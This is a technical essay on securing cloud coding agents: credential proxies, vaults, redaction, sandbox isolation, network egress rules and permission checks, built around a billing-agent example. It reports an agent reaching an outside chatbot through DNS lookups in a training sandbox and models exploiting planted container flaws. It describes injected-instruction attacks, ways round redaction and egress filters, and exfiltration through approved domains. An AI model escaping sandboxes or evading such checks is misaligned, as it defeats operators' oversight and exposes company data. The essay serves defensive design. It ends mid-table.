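The proxy's checks seem to have changed. When Anthropic introduced the proxy in October 2025, it said the proxy allowed a session to push only to its configured branch. The current documentation no longer describes that check and leaves the choice of branches to GitHub.

Anthropic warns that a branch rule won't stop a session if the connected GitHub access can bypass the rule. If an administrator connects an account that can push directly to the main branch, even though the rules forbid this for everyone else, the billing agent could do the same. An account without that privilege would be safer.

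### Possessing a credential and using it

A program that has the GitHub token can copy it to another computer and use it after the session ends, for anything the token permits. If the token stays behind a proxy, the program can use it only during the session and only for requests the proxy allows. The proxy can also log every request. If the company discovers an attack, it can end the session instead of replacing a token that other systems may depend on.

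However, a proxy cannot determine why a program is making a request. Suppose a malicious library adds a back door to the invoice code and pushes it to the agent's branch. The proxy cannot distinguish this push from the agent's own, so it adds the real token and forwards the request. Security engineers call a proxy in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

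An attacker can also steal data through an approved website if the agent's credential for it is too permissive, and Anthropic warns developers to prevent this. If the billing agent's token also covered a public repository, a malicious program could push the private source code there without seeing the token. The company should therefore scope a token behind a proxy as strictly as one stored on the machine.

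### Placeholders for other services

Git is easy to connect to a proxy because builders can set its remote to the proxy's address. Many other programs are written to read a key and send it themselves, so builders give them a placeholder key.

*Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) shows how this works for agents on Google's Gemini API. The sandbox's `GH_TOKEN` variable is set to "dummy", which satisfies the GitHub command-line tool's check for a token. When the tool sends "dummy" to GitHub, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real token.

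Managed Agents offers the same method for keys that developers store with Anthropic. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that if a developer changes a key, running sessions use the new value on their next call. Companies that run their own sandboxes have to build their own proxy to get this protection. OpenAI advises developers to use such a proxy, which it calls a credential broker, for third-party services where possible.

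An attacker who copies the placeholder does not get the real key, provided that the proxy inserts the key only into requests to approved servers. If the proxy replaced the placeholder in every outgoing request, a malicious library could send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the proxy would insert the real key into that request.

Managed Agents can restrict each key to certain hosts. It also has an unrestricted setting, which replaces the placeholder with the real key for any host the session can contact. Anthropic notes that the session's network policy is then the only limit on where the key can go. If the session also had full internet access, a single command would be enough to steal the key.

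Placeholders also break some programs. Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the service, so the proxy has to decrypt a request to replace the placeholder, then encrypt it again. The builders must therefore install the proxy's certificate on the machine so that programs accept the proxy in place of the real service. Some programs also ignore the usual proxy settings. Anthropic notes that the `fetch` function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, connects directly by default.

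Docker's *Credentials* covers two other problems. Some programs check the format of a key when they start and would reject Docker's usual placeholder, `proxy-managed`. Others send the key in the body of a request, while the proxy normally writes it in a header. For both, Docker allows a custom placeholder, which the proxy replaces anywhere in the traffic to a chosen domain. Programs that use a key to sign their requests are harder to support because they never send the key, so the proxy has nothing to replace.

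In the billing task, a placeholder should work for the package server, since package managers usually download over the web. It probably won't work for the staging database, because most databases use their own protocols. The company could run a proxy designed for its database, but it may be simpler to create a login so limited that the machine can safely hold it.

### A vault behind a tool proxy

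Managed Agents keeps the credentials for its MCP tools in a vault, a service that stores credentials and gives them only to approved programs. When the model calls a tool to open a pull request, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the GitHub credential from the vault, makes the request and returns the result. Neither the execution machine nor the harness receives the credential.

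With a placeholder, a program on the machine writes the request and the proxy only adds the key, whereas a tool allows only the requests its builder chose to support. For example, a pull-request tool could be limited to one repository and have no option to merge. An attacker who controls the machine can't read the tool's credential. Unless the session token is also on the machine, the attacker has to trick the model into calling the tool.

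The disadvantage is that the agent can do only what someone has built a tool for. The invoice tests, for example, open their own database connection and cannot make an MCP call instead. Elsewhere in the developer guide, *Managed Agents* says that MCP servers often need a different kind of credential from the service's ordinary API. It warns developers not to get around such problems by pasting a key into the prompt, because the key would stay in the session's history.

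The same guide says that anyone with a developer role in an API workspace can attach the workspace's vaults to a session. They can't read the secrets, but they can start an agent that uses them. If this is still how vaults work, storing an engineer's token in a vault does not limit the token to that engineer's sessions. Companies that want this limit would probably need separate workspaces or their own checks.

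### Whether the harness should hold credentials

Mendral and Anthropic both run the harness outside the execution machine but handle credentials differently. Luzzardi says Mendral's harness holds the model keys, users' tokens and database access. Anthropic says its harness never receives the credentials for the tools it calls.

A malicious library on the execution machine can't read the credentials in either design. The designs differ in what an attacker could do by exploiting a security flaw in the harness. The harness reads the result of every tool call, including text that an attacker may have written, and at Mendral it works for dozens of engineers in the same organization. An attacker who took over Mendral's harness could copy the tokens it held and use them elsewhere. At Anthropic, the attacker would have only the session tokens and could use the credentials only through the proxy.

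Anthropic's design adds a proxy and a vault, which the company has to build and protect. They hold many credentials in one place, so a break-in there could be worse than one in a harness. But the proxy should be easier to secure than a harness, because its job is simpler and it doesn't have to interpret long outputs from an untrusted machine. A small company may still reasonably keep credentials in the harness, because it would have fewer services to maintain.

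Builders can also move credentials out of the sandbox without moving the harness. OpenInspect's harness runs inside the sandbox, but Murray told Latent Space that some of its newer tools call the control plane, so the secrets for those tools don't need to be in the sandbox.

### Redaction and its gaps

If a secret has to be on the machine, builders can try to keep it from reaching the model. Hogan and Saripalli write that Cursor removes secrets from tool results and scans commits and commit messages for them. Cursor also gives agents a scoped Git remote that goes through a proxy.

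Redaction is useful against accidental leaks. If a failed invoice test prints the staging password in its error message, Cursor's software can replace the password before the message reaches the model. Scanning commits could catch the password if the agent copied it into a test file.

If redaction works by looking for matching text, as it usually does, Hogan and Saripalli overstate its protection when they say it prevents the agent from reading secret values "even if it tries". They don't explain how Cursor's version works, but the two common approaches both have gaps.

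Software can search for the exact secrets a user has stored, but this misses any others, such as a password in an old configuration file. It can also search for recognizable formats, such as the fixed letters at the start of a GitHub token. This can find tokens the user hasn't stored, but most database passwords have no particular format.

A small change in a secret's text can cause an exact search to miss it. If the staging password is `blue@47`, a program that puts it in a database URL will normally write it as `blue%4047`. Debugging output may show a password in Base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and numbers. The search would miss both versions, but anyone can easily convert them back. An agent under an attacker's influence could encode the password deliberately, or print it one character at a time. Cursor's agents also record their screens to demonstrate their work, and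 a text search would not find a password in a video.

Redaction also doesn't stop a program on the machine from reading a secret and sending it directly to another server. The output that reaches the model might contain only the word "done".

### Whether narrow scopes are enough

Anthropic objects to narrow tokens because relying on them assumes a limit on what Claude can do with one. This objection applies only to the actions a token allows, since it is uncertain what a clever attacker or model can achieve with them. If GitHub blocks a token from reading the payroll repository, a more intelligent model with the same token can't read it either, unless it finds a flaw in GitHub.

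For example, an agent that can push a branch to the billing repository may be able to steal the keys for deploying the product, even though a person has to approve the change before it becomes part of the product. Many companies automatically run their tests on every new branch, on a separate machine that may hold those keys and other secrets. An agent could change a test script so that it sends the keys to an outside server, then push the branch, and the script would run before anyone reviewed it. Giving a token read-only access to test results, as micahflee recommends, doesn't prevent this if the token can also push code.

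Anthropic is therefore right that a narrow scope can be misleading, but its solution of keeping the token out of the sandbox doesn't remove the problem. The same push would start the same tests if the token were behind a proxy. Hiding the token prevents an attacker from stealing it and, in the case that worried Anthropic, from using it to start new sessions. The company using the agent still has to limit what the token can do and consider what each permitted action might trigger. In this example, it should remove the deployment keys from the machine that tests unreviewed branches.

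### The billing task's credentials

The best arrangement for the billing task combines several of these methods. The table lists pushing the branch and opening the pull request separately because they can use different credentials. It also includes the harness's model key.

| Credential | Best location | Narrowest practical scope | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for cloning the repository | Git proxy, or the service that clones the code before the agent starts | Read the billing repository, for this session | Code on the machine can copy the source code |
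| Token for the package server | Credential proxy that sends it only to that server | Download the rounding library, for this session | Code on the machine can copy the library |
| Login for the staging database | The execution machine, unless the company has a proxy for its database | Read and write the invoice test tables, with no real customer data, until the session ends | An attacker can copy the login and damage the test data until it expires |
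| Token for pushing the branch | Git proxy | Write to the billing repository, with the proxy or GitHub's rules allowing only the agent's branch | Malicious code can enter the branch and run in automated tests |
| Token for opening the pull request | Vault behind a tool proxy | Open and update pull requests in the billing repository, with no option to merge | A misleading description may persuade a reviewer to approve a bad change |
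| Model API key | The harness's server, or a proxy in front of the model provider | Call the chosen model, up to a spending limit | An attacker who takes over the harness can spend up to the limit and send the model company data |

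## Isolating the machine and limiting its network access

Even with narrowly scoped credentials, the billing agent's execution machine holds the company's source code and a working staging login. A malicious library that took over the machine could try to break out onto the host, the physical computer underneath, and from there reach other sessions or customers. It could also send the source code out over the network without breaking out. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the host and the network as separate boundaries with separate defenses, since a machine that no program can break out of may still have an open internet connection.

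### Which kernel runs the commands

A program opens a file or a network connection by making a system call, a request to the kernel at the core of the operating system. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a kernel can often take control of everything that runs on it. The main forms of isolation differ in which kernel receives the agent's system calls.

The lightest form of isolation runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the host's kernel and restricts which files and connections they can use. Bubblewrap and Landlock do this on Linux, and Seatbelt does it on macOS. Claude Code's built-in sandbox works this way, but it covers only shell commands. Anthropic says the program's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the host. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime applies the same restrictions to the whole program. On Linux,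 however, the runtime builds its list of protected files when it starts, so it doesn't protect the Git hooks of a repository that the agent clones later.

A container gives a group of processes what looks like its own computer. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) explains the three Linux features behind this. Namespaces give the processes their own view of the files and the network, control groups limit their memory and processor time, and seccomp blocks some system calls. The remaining calls go to the host's kernel, which all containers on the host share.

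Google's gVisor puts another program between the container and the host's kernel. Its Sentry process intercepts the container's system calls and responds as Linux would, while a second process, the Gofer, handles access to files. An attacker would have to exploit gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the host's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service.

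A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. To reach the host, an attacker has to break through the hypervisor and the software that imitates hardware such as disks and network cards. A microVM leaves out most of the imitated hardware, so it starts faster and has less code to attack. Firecracker, originally built for Amazon's cloud, is the best-known program for running microVMs.

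| | Kernel that receives the system calls | Typical start-up | Ability to run a full application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The host's | Milliseconds | Uses the host's programs, within the restrictions |
| Container | The host's | Under a second once the image is on the host | Runs most server software, but running Docker inside is awkward |
| gVisor | gVisor's imitation of Linux | Similar to a container | Runs most server software, but some build tools run slowly or fail |
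| MicroVM or full virtual machine | Its own | From about an eighth of a second to many seconds | Runs nearly everything, including Docker. Android emulators need extra support. |

### Docker and Android inside the box

A coding agent has to start the company's software to test it. Murray told Latent Space that most of the teams he works with use Docker Compose, a tool that starts several containers together, or something similar. Suppose the invoice service needs a database, a message queue and a tax calculator, each in its own container. An agent already running in a container would have to start those three from inside it.

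Builders usually let a container run other containers by giving the outer one extra privileges or access to the host's Docker service. Both weaken the isolation. For example, a program that controls the host's Docker service can generally control the host. A virtual machine avoids the problem by running its own Docker service. Murray recommends Docker for the application's services but not necessarily for the agent. The agent can easily work in a virtual machine that runs the company's usual containers.

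Android development is harder because the Android emulator is itself a virtual machine. Running it on the agent's machine requires nested virtualization, one virtual machine inside another. Yan said Devin's support for this was still in beta in mid-2026 because of performance problems. iPhone software and some Windows programs need a different operating system. Devin's design allows for machines that run other operating systems because the harness runs elsewhere, but Cognition was still working on them at the time.

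### Cognition's case for virtual machines

Cognition chose virtual machines partly because they can run applications that use Docker, and partly because it can save a machine's whole state. Its other main argument is security. In its April 2026 article on building cloud agents, Cognition wrote that containers share a kernel, "which means one compromised session can access every other container's filesystems", along with the other containers' credentials and network connections.

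This is wrong as written. Containers share a kernel, but namespaces keep them out of each other's files, so an attacker has to break out of the container first. Cognition's *The Cost of Building Cloud Agents* (2026), published three days earlier, included that condition, saying a session could reach the others "if an agent triggers a kernel-level escape".

Independent work shows that such escapes are possible. Rashidi checked the US government's vulnerability database and confirmed a 2024 flaw in runc, the program that normally starts Docker's containers. The flaw let a specially made container reach the host's files. Although runc's developers have since fixed it, the flaw shows that parts other than the kernel can fail. Rashidi also describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test in which researchers deliberately weakened containers. Capable models found and exploited the weaknesses, which included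 kernel flaws and configuration mistakes. The test shows that an agent can be the attacker, with no outsider involved. It doesn't measure how often a model would escape from a well-maintained container, because the researchers planted the flaws.

Virtual machines can fail too. A flaw in the hypervisor would create a path from one Devin session to another's files, although Cognition says there is "no path". Anthropic warns that virtual machines aren't automatically more secure than gVisor, because their security depends heavily on the hypervisor and the emulated hardware.

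How Firecracker is set up also matters, so two products that advertise it can offer different protection. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) describes Firecracker's jailer, which removes the Firecracker process's privileges so that an attacker who breaks out of the virtual machine still has little access. In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) presents an open-source agent sandbox built on Firecracker and acknowledges that its first version doesn't use the jailer.

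Cognition also says that the industry agrees on virtual machines for running untrusted code. Prasakis gives some support for this. He notes that Amazon uses Firecracker for two of its cloud services and that E2B and Vercel, which rent out agent sandboxes, use microVMs. In his table of 22 agent sandboxes, 12 give the agent its own kernel, seven share the host's kernel by default, and the other three are mixed or rely on a programming language's own isolation. He was looking for products similar to his own microVM sandbox, so the table probably overstates how common microVMs are. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* says that each Managed Agents session gets "a fresh Linux container", though a container can run on gVisor or in a virtual machine.

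Cognition is right that a virtual machine is normally a stronger boundary than an ordinary container, because the attacker faces a small hypervisor instead of the large set of system calls that Linux offers. How much this matters depends on who else is on the host. For Cognition, an escape could expose one customer's code to another customer. If a company runs only its own agents on its own host, an escape could expose one internal session to another. That is a smaller danger, though still serious if the sessions have different permissions. Such a company could give each team a virtual machine and run that team's sessions in containers inside it.

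A company can't tell from the research whether to work first on virtual machines or on narrower credentials. Rashidi found that none of the isolation studies he reviewed had compared its defense with an access-control system on a shared benchmark.

### What stronger isolation costs

Firecracker's developers claim that a microVM starts running its application within 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory, and that one host can create up to 150 microVMs per second. The memory figure excludes what the microVM's own kernel and programs use. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured a startup time of 1,913 milliseconds for Kata Containers, which runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine. The two startup figures come from different tests, and the paper is about Edera, a competing product.

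Neither delay matters much for a coding task, because cloning a large repository and installing its libraries takes far longer. A slowdown that lasts throughout the task can add more time. *Goldilocks Isolation* found that copying memory was noticeably slower on both Firecracker and gVisor than on the other systems it tested.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment of agents, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20% to 40% to sequential file reads. It calls this acceptable because each call to the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. That reasoning suits agents that mostly call outside services, but a coding agent spends much of its time reading files, and the model has to wait for the results. If the billing agent's builds and tests spent ten minutes reading files, gVisor would add two to four minutes. *Sandlock*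 (2026), which proposes a restricted-process tool that starts in under 10 milliseconds, warns that gVisor causes compatibility problems for build tools that depend on unusual details of Linux.

Containers add overhead too. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found that Docker reduced network throughput by 9.84% compared with running directly on the host. gVisor reduced throughput far more, and its method of accessing files also severely slowed it. These results are five years old, and gVisor may have improved since.

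A separate kernel can improve performance when neighboring programs use memory heavily. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a test program alongside such neighbors, adding one every ten minutes until there were seven. The test program slowed down in an ordinary container and in gVisor as the neighbors competed for the host kernel's memory system. It did not slow down on Firecracker, because each microVM's own kernel managed its memory after start-up. A company that runs hundreds of agents per host would get steadier test times by giving each agent a separate kernel.

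Engineering may be the largest cost. Cognition says its own microVM system took more than a year of work on the hypervisor. Most companies can rent microVMs instead, so this cost applies mainly to those building a service like Devin.

### Checking each connection

None of these barriers stops a program from sending data over a network connection the machine is allowed to use. For that, builders use egress control, usually by sending all outgoing traffic through a proxy.

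In Ghosh's system, the microVM has no network card, and its programs can reach the outside only through a channel to a proxy on the host. When the billing agent installs the rounding library, the package manager requests a connection to the company's package server. The proxy compares the server's name with a list of allowed hosts, then looks up the server's numeric address itself.

The proxy handles the name lookup because a program can send data out in the names it looks up, and an attacker who runs a name server can receive it. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about an agent in a training sandbox that reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, a path that the network filter didn't cover.

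Next, the proxy refuses any address on a private network, so a public-looking name can't lead to the company's internal systems. It also refuses the addresses of cloud metadata services, which can give credentials to programs running on a cloud machine. It then connects to the exact address it checked, in case the name points to a different one a moment later. Finally, it checks that the server name in the encrypted connection's opening message matches the one the program requested.

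Many proxies don't look inside encrypted traffic. Anthropic says its sandbox runtime doesn't by default, and relies on the host name the program supplies. Code in the sandbox could therefore request an allowed host name and use the connection to reach a different site served by the same provider.

A proxy that decrypts traffic, as some already do to add credentials, can apply finer rules. It can check a request's method, which distinguishes reading from writing, and its path, which identifies the item. It can also check whose credential the request carries. *Sandlock* notes that none of the common isolation tools it compared has built-in rules for methods and paths, so builders generally have to add them.

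| What the proxy checks | Example for the billing task | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Connect only to the code host and the package server | A program uploads the source code to another account on the code host |
| Method and path | Download the rounding library, but publish nothing | A program misuses whichever requests the rule permits |
| Identity | Accept only this session's credential | A program uses that credential for something it permits but nobody wanted |

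### An approved domain in Cowork

The attack on Claude Cowork sent the user's files out through Anthropic's own API, whose address had to be on the allowed list. Anthropic says the sandbox worked as designed.

Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain gives the agent every function reachable there, though it had thought of its list as a filter on destinations. The billing agent's list has the same problem because it allows the company's code host, which also stores millions of other people's repositories. An attacker could supply a token for one of those repositories and have the agent push the company's code to it.

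Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the virtual machine's own session token, so it checks the sender's identity as well as the destination. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf. The equivalent for the billing agent would be a Git proxy that rejects any credential except the session's.

Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its API servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other customers'. A program that gains root in the virtual machine might disable that proxy. Ghosh's system gives each microVM its own proxy on the host, which also identifies where a request came from and which the agent can't access. This seems better for background agents, since their builders control the host.

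Anthropic says its hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable, while the allowlist proxy it wrote failed. In the phishing exercise, too, the data left through an unblocked connection. Two incidents at one company are a small sample, but they suggest that builders who already use a good virtual machine should check their network rules next.

### Why builders don't block everything

Blocking all network access would prevent most of this, but also much of the work. The billing agent has to download the rounding library and several public ones, and some packages download more files from other sites during installation. If the list of allowed sites leaves out one that a package needs, the installation fails.

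A company can allow fewer sites by installing libraries in advance or running a package server that keeps copies of approved ones. But a package server that fetches missing packages on request can also relay a workspace's data to other sites. Ghosh gives the public proxy for Go packages as an example of an allowed host that could do this.

Web research is harder to cover with an allowlist, because nobody knows beforehand which page explains an error message. If the harness runs outside the execution machine, it can search the web and return the results as text, so the machine doesn't need open web access. A search query can still contain confidential text that the model has read, and the results can contain injected instructions. Claude Code lowers the injection risk by summarizing search results before the main model reads them.

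Products have settled on very different defaults:

| Product | Default network access |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's hosted cloud sessions | Anthropic's list of allowed domains |
| Claude Code's sandbox runtime | None |
| Anthropic's example development container | Only domains on a list |
| Codex cloud | Internet during setup, none while the agent works |
| Google's Managed Agents API | The public internet |
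| Claude Managed Agents, when a developer sets up the environment through the API | Unrestricted |

The last row is the least certain because it comes from *Claude Managed Agents Environments*, a user's personal notes. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes Google's default and adds that the sandbox starts with no general credentials for the customer's project. That protects the company's internal systems, but a malicious library could still send the source code to any public server.

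In Ghosh's compromise, a request for an unlisted site waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. This could work well for an engineer at her desk. A background agent working overnight would usually get no answer, so its builders have to decide in advance which sites it can reach.

### Machines the customer runs

The billing agent's staging database is on the company's own network, where a machine in a vendor's cloud normally can't reach it. This is one reason to run the execution machine inside that network, and rules about where data may go are another. Anthropic offers tunnels that let its hosted agents call MCP servers on a private network, but the invoice tests connect directly to the database, so a tunnel for tool calls wouldn't give them access to it.

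With Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes for Managed Agents, a worker program on the customer's machine collects sessions from a queue and runs their tool calls, while the harness stays with Anthropic. Data then ends up in several places:

| Data | Where it is |
|---|---|
| Repository, installed libraries and running programs | The customer's machine |
| Commands, their output and any file contents the model reads | Both the customer's machine and Anthropic |
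| Session transcript | Anthropic, until the customer deletes it |
| Skills and memories | Anthropic, with a working copy on the customer's machine during the session |

The transcripts can rule the product out for some companies. Anthropic says these sessions don't qualify for its zero-data-retention terms or for use with health records under the US law HIPAA. It now also lets customers run the whole Managed Agents service themselves, and the zero-data-retention exclusion doesn't apply to that version.

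Anthropic's *Security model* makes customers who run the machine themselves responsible for hardening its software image, restricting its network access, protecting its keys and isolating untrusted sessions from each other. Anthropic doesn't inspect the image and couldn't detect malicious software in it. Without firewall rules, a compromised command could contact any server on the internet. The service also can't attach a GitHub repository to sessions on a customer's machine, so the company has to clone the billing code and supply the Git credential itself.

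The simplest setup gives little isolation. Anthropic's instructions from June 2026 start with a worker that runs every session's commands directly on its host, then show how to create a separate sandbox for each session. The worker needs an environment key, which lets it take sessions from the queue and submit results. If a malicious library copied that key, it could interfere with other people's sessions in the same queue. Anthropic now provides a per-session secret that the worker can use instead, and recommends separate environments for users who don't trust each other.

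A worker that crashes can leave a session's memories on disk, where the next session might read them. Marking a memory store read-only protects the copy on Anthropic's servers, but the agent's shell commands can still change the local copy, and the agent will then usually read the altered version for the rest of the session.

Devin Outposts divides data and duties in much the same way, and Cognition's cloud receives the file contents and test results that the model needs. Cursor also offers self-hosted workers. If their agent loop runs outside the agent's machine, as it does for Cursor's other cloud agents, then Cursor receives whatever the model reads too.

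When a company hosts Claude Code's cloud sessions, the harness also runs on the company's machine, and more of the processing happens inside its network. Claude Code still sends the prompts and the files it reads to the model provider, and Anthropic points out that no form of isolation changes this.

Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* strongly recommends the hosted version for most large companies and tells the others to assign engineers to setup and maintenance. Cognition gives its customers similar advice. Both companies earn money from hosting, but the amount of work involved in self-hosting supports their advice. A company without people to maintain firewall rules and machine images could be less secure running agents on its own network, where a compromised agent may be able to reach internal systems that it couldn't reach from a vendor's cloud.

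### What security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on their computers to watch for suspicious activity, such as an unfamiliar program reading password files, and alert the security team. Business customers evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why this software could not monitor what Claude was doing. The software was running on the host, where the whole virtual machine appears as a single process, so the isolation that confined Claude also hid its activity.

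Anthropic's current answer is to let administrators export Cowork's event logs. It concedes that reading logs afterward is not the same as live monitoring.

Background agents in virtual machines pose the same problem. If the machines belong to a vendor, the customer's monitoring software isn't on the host. A company that runs its own can install the software inside each virtual machine, but an attacker who becomes root there may be able to switch it off. Ordinary containers all use the host's kernel, which makes them easier to escape from than virtual machines but also lets software on the host observe every process.

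Builders can partly make up for the loss by recording what crosses the boundary. Ghosh's system creates a signed record of every command started from the host, every outgoing connection and every repository file the agent's work changes. The agent can't alter these records, because the program that signs them runs outside the virtual machine. The records don't cover processes started by those commands, so a malicious installation script would appear only if it tried to connect to something or changed files in the repository. For most encrypted connections, the record shows the server's name but not the data sent.

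A harness outside the machine adds a log of the commands the model requested and their output, and engineers can compare the two records. If the billing agent ran only the invoice tests but the machine contacted an unfamiliar server, engineers would have good reason to investigate. Data leaving through the code host would be much harder to notice, because the agent contacts that host on every task. Anthropic warns that once an injected instruction has caused such a leak, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

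## Whose permissions the agent uses and where they are checked

An agent can give people access they shouldn't have even if nobody attacks it. Walden Yan told Latent Space about one way this happens. Several employees use the same agent, which connects to GitHub through a single GitHub app, a software account that has its own permissions. The employees have different permissions on GitHub, but GitHub checks only the app's permissions.

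Suppose Ana works on billing and Ben works on payroll:

| | Billing repository | Payroll repository |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Read and write | No access |
| Ben | No access | Read and write |
| The agent's GitHub app | Read and write | Read and write |

Ana asks the agent in Slack to make invoice rounding match payroll's. The agent clones the payroll repository, finds the rounding function and copies it into a billing pull request. GitHub allows every step because the app has the necessary rights. Ana can now read code that she doesn't have permission to view on GitHub. If she had asked for a change to the payroll code, the agent could have pushed that too. An attacker could get the same access through her session by putting an instruction in a billing README.

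The agent has become a confused deputy, as a credential proxy can. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) quotes Hardy's 1988 description of such a program, which "runs with authority stemming from two sources" and "has no way to keep them apart". Here the company gives the agent access to payroll, and Ana gives it instructions.

Yan's rule is to put only narrowly scoped secrets on the machine, so Ana's session would get a token that covers only the billing repository. But a program outside the machine has to choose that token, and it needs a policy on whose permissions apply.

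### The requester's rights, the agent's, or both

The company could have the agent act with the requester's rights, give it its own identity, or allow only actions that both the requester and the agent are permitted to take.

| Policy | Ana asks for payroll code | Scheduled task with no requester | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester's rights | GitHub refuses | Needs a stored credential from its creator | The agent gets all of Ana's access, including what the task doesn't need |
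| Agent's own rights | The agent can supply it | Runs normally | Everyone who can use the agent shares its access |
| Only rights held by both | The request fails | Needs a named owner or its own list of rights | The company must know each person's rights in every system |

Cognition writes that each session must inherit the permissions of the engineer who started it in every system it touches. This solves the payroll problem, but it can make an attack on the agent more damaging. If Ana also administers the company's cloud account, an instruction hidden in a README could make the agent use that access during a simple invoice fix.

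Shared sessions make permissions more complicated. Suppose Ben joins Ana's Slack thread and asks for a payroll change. If the agent uses Ana's token, the request fails. If the harness switches to Ben's token, the agent can read payroll code and post parts of it in the thread, where Ana will see them. The company therefore has to consider who can read the agent's output as well as who gave the instruction.

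No one requests each run of a nightly update to the billing libraries. If the agent runs it with a token from the engineer who set it up, the task may stop working when she leaves the company, or gain permissions it doesn't need if she moves to a more senior job.

An agent with its own identity avoids both problems, but the company then has to limit who can use it. GitHub does this for its background agent, Copilot cloud agent. Only people with write access to a repository can start the agent there, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, the agent can't access any other repository, so Ana couldn't use it to read payroll code, but someone with rights to both repositories couldn't use it for a change that spans them either.

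A separate identity can also weaken code review. Many companies require a second person to approve each change. If Ana asks for a change and the agent opens the pull request under its own name, she could approve it herself without anyone else looking at the code. GitHub doesn't let the person who asked Copilot for a pull request approve it. For scheduled tasks, it treats the task's creator as the requester.

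The safest policy for Ana and Ben is to give a session only the rights that both the requester and the agent hold. Ana's session can then use only the billing repository. If Ben also gives instructions, the session is limited to rights that Ana, Ben and the agent all hold. There are none, so Ben has to start his own session. For the nightly update, which has no requester, the company could name an owner and check her current rights before each run. It shouldn't let a task with no requester use all of the agent's rights, because anyone who could schedule a task could then get around the policy.

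The same principle works when one agent delegates to another. Hegelich and colleagues require a helper agent's rights to be a subset of those of the agent that started it, so delegation can never add rights.

Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend. A blend makes sense for a shared coding agent. The agent can use its own account, so that anyone reading the logs can tell its work from Ana's, while the company limits each session to what Ana may do.

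### When the harness has the stronger tools

When the harness runs outside the execution machine, a misled model can still trigger actions that use the harness's credentials. In the Hacker News discussion of Luzzardi's article, the commenter zmmmmm made this the main objection to separation. The commenter argued that if the harness can do something the model can't, and the model can trigger it under certain conditions, builders have to assume that the model will find those conditions.

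For example, instructions in a malicious README might cause the model to call a tool that deploys the billing service to customers. Anthropic's arrangement keeps credentials out of the harness, but it doesn't prevent this, because the proxy still makes the call.

The commenter trusts the harness barely more than the model, because harnesses change so quickly, and so prefers to run the harness inside the sandbox. That doesn't solve the problem if the harness keeps the same tools, because code on the machine could attack them directly. Distrust of the harness is a better argument for moving permission checks out of it, and zmmmmm expects a dedicated security layer to handle them eventually.

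Builders can reduce the danger by giving the model narrow tools. A tool such as `github_request(method, path, body)` lets the model attempt anything the credential permits. With `open_pull_request(title, description)`, the harness takes the repository and branch from the session's record, so the model can't choose another repository, such as the payroll one.

Fixed checks can limit the remaining arguments. In the same discussion, a Mendral developer said the company applies the same permission checks whether a request to read a memory comes through its API or from the model. This works as long as the harness gets the user's identity from a verified login. If it relied on a name in the conversation, an attacker could impersonate a user by writing "I am Ben".

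The harness can wait for a person before taking actions that nobody can undo. Copilot can open a draft pull request but can't mark it as ready for review, approve it or merge it. GitHub also doesn't run automated workflows on Copilot's code until someone with write access approves them, which makes it harder for an altered test script to steal deployment keys. But administrators can turn off this requirement, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), which warns that workflows may have access to secrets. GitHub added the option because waiting for approval delays test results.

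These measures have limits. A narrow tool can still do harm within its purpose, for example by opening a pull request with a misleading description. Narrow tools also take work to build, and large companies need many of them. Cognition says Stripe's internal server for agent tools has more than 400. A coding agent also needs a shell, and restricting the shell to a narrow purpose would make it much less useful. Human approval works best for a few important decisions, because people who see too many requests approve almost everything, and nobody may be awake to answer them at night.

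### Four places for a check

Builders can place a check at several points between the model and the system it wants to change.

| Place | Example in the billing task | How an attacker might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's tool list | Offer no tool for merging | Do the same thing through the shell |
| The harness | Refuse any push to the main branch | Disguise the command or exploit a flaw in the harness |
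| A separate validating process | Block the upload of a sensitive file | Put the upload in a script that the validator doesn't read |
| The receiving service | Have GitHub reject pushes to the main branch | Use an account that can bypass the rule |

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that leaves some tools off the list it gives its model. During planning, the model gets only read-only tools, and each helper agent gets a fixed selection. A model is unlikely to request a tool it doesn't know about, but it can write any name in a tool call, so the harness should also refuse calls to tools that aren't on the list.

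OpenDev's harness adds approval rules, a list of dangerous command patterns and scripts that users can write to block a call. Bui says the safety layers are independent, so the failure of one doesn't compromise the others. This is reasonable if one rule contains a mistake, but an attacker who took over the harness could probably disable all of these checks, because the harness runs them. In *AGENTKERNEL*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticize agent-governance software in general for sharing a process with the agent, and propose moving such checks into a separate operating-system layer.

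Hegelich and colleagues compared several kinds of check on 132 harmful and 120 legitimate tool calls:

| Check | Harmful calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden text patterns | 43.9% | 0% |
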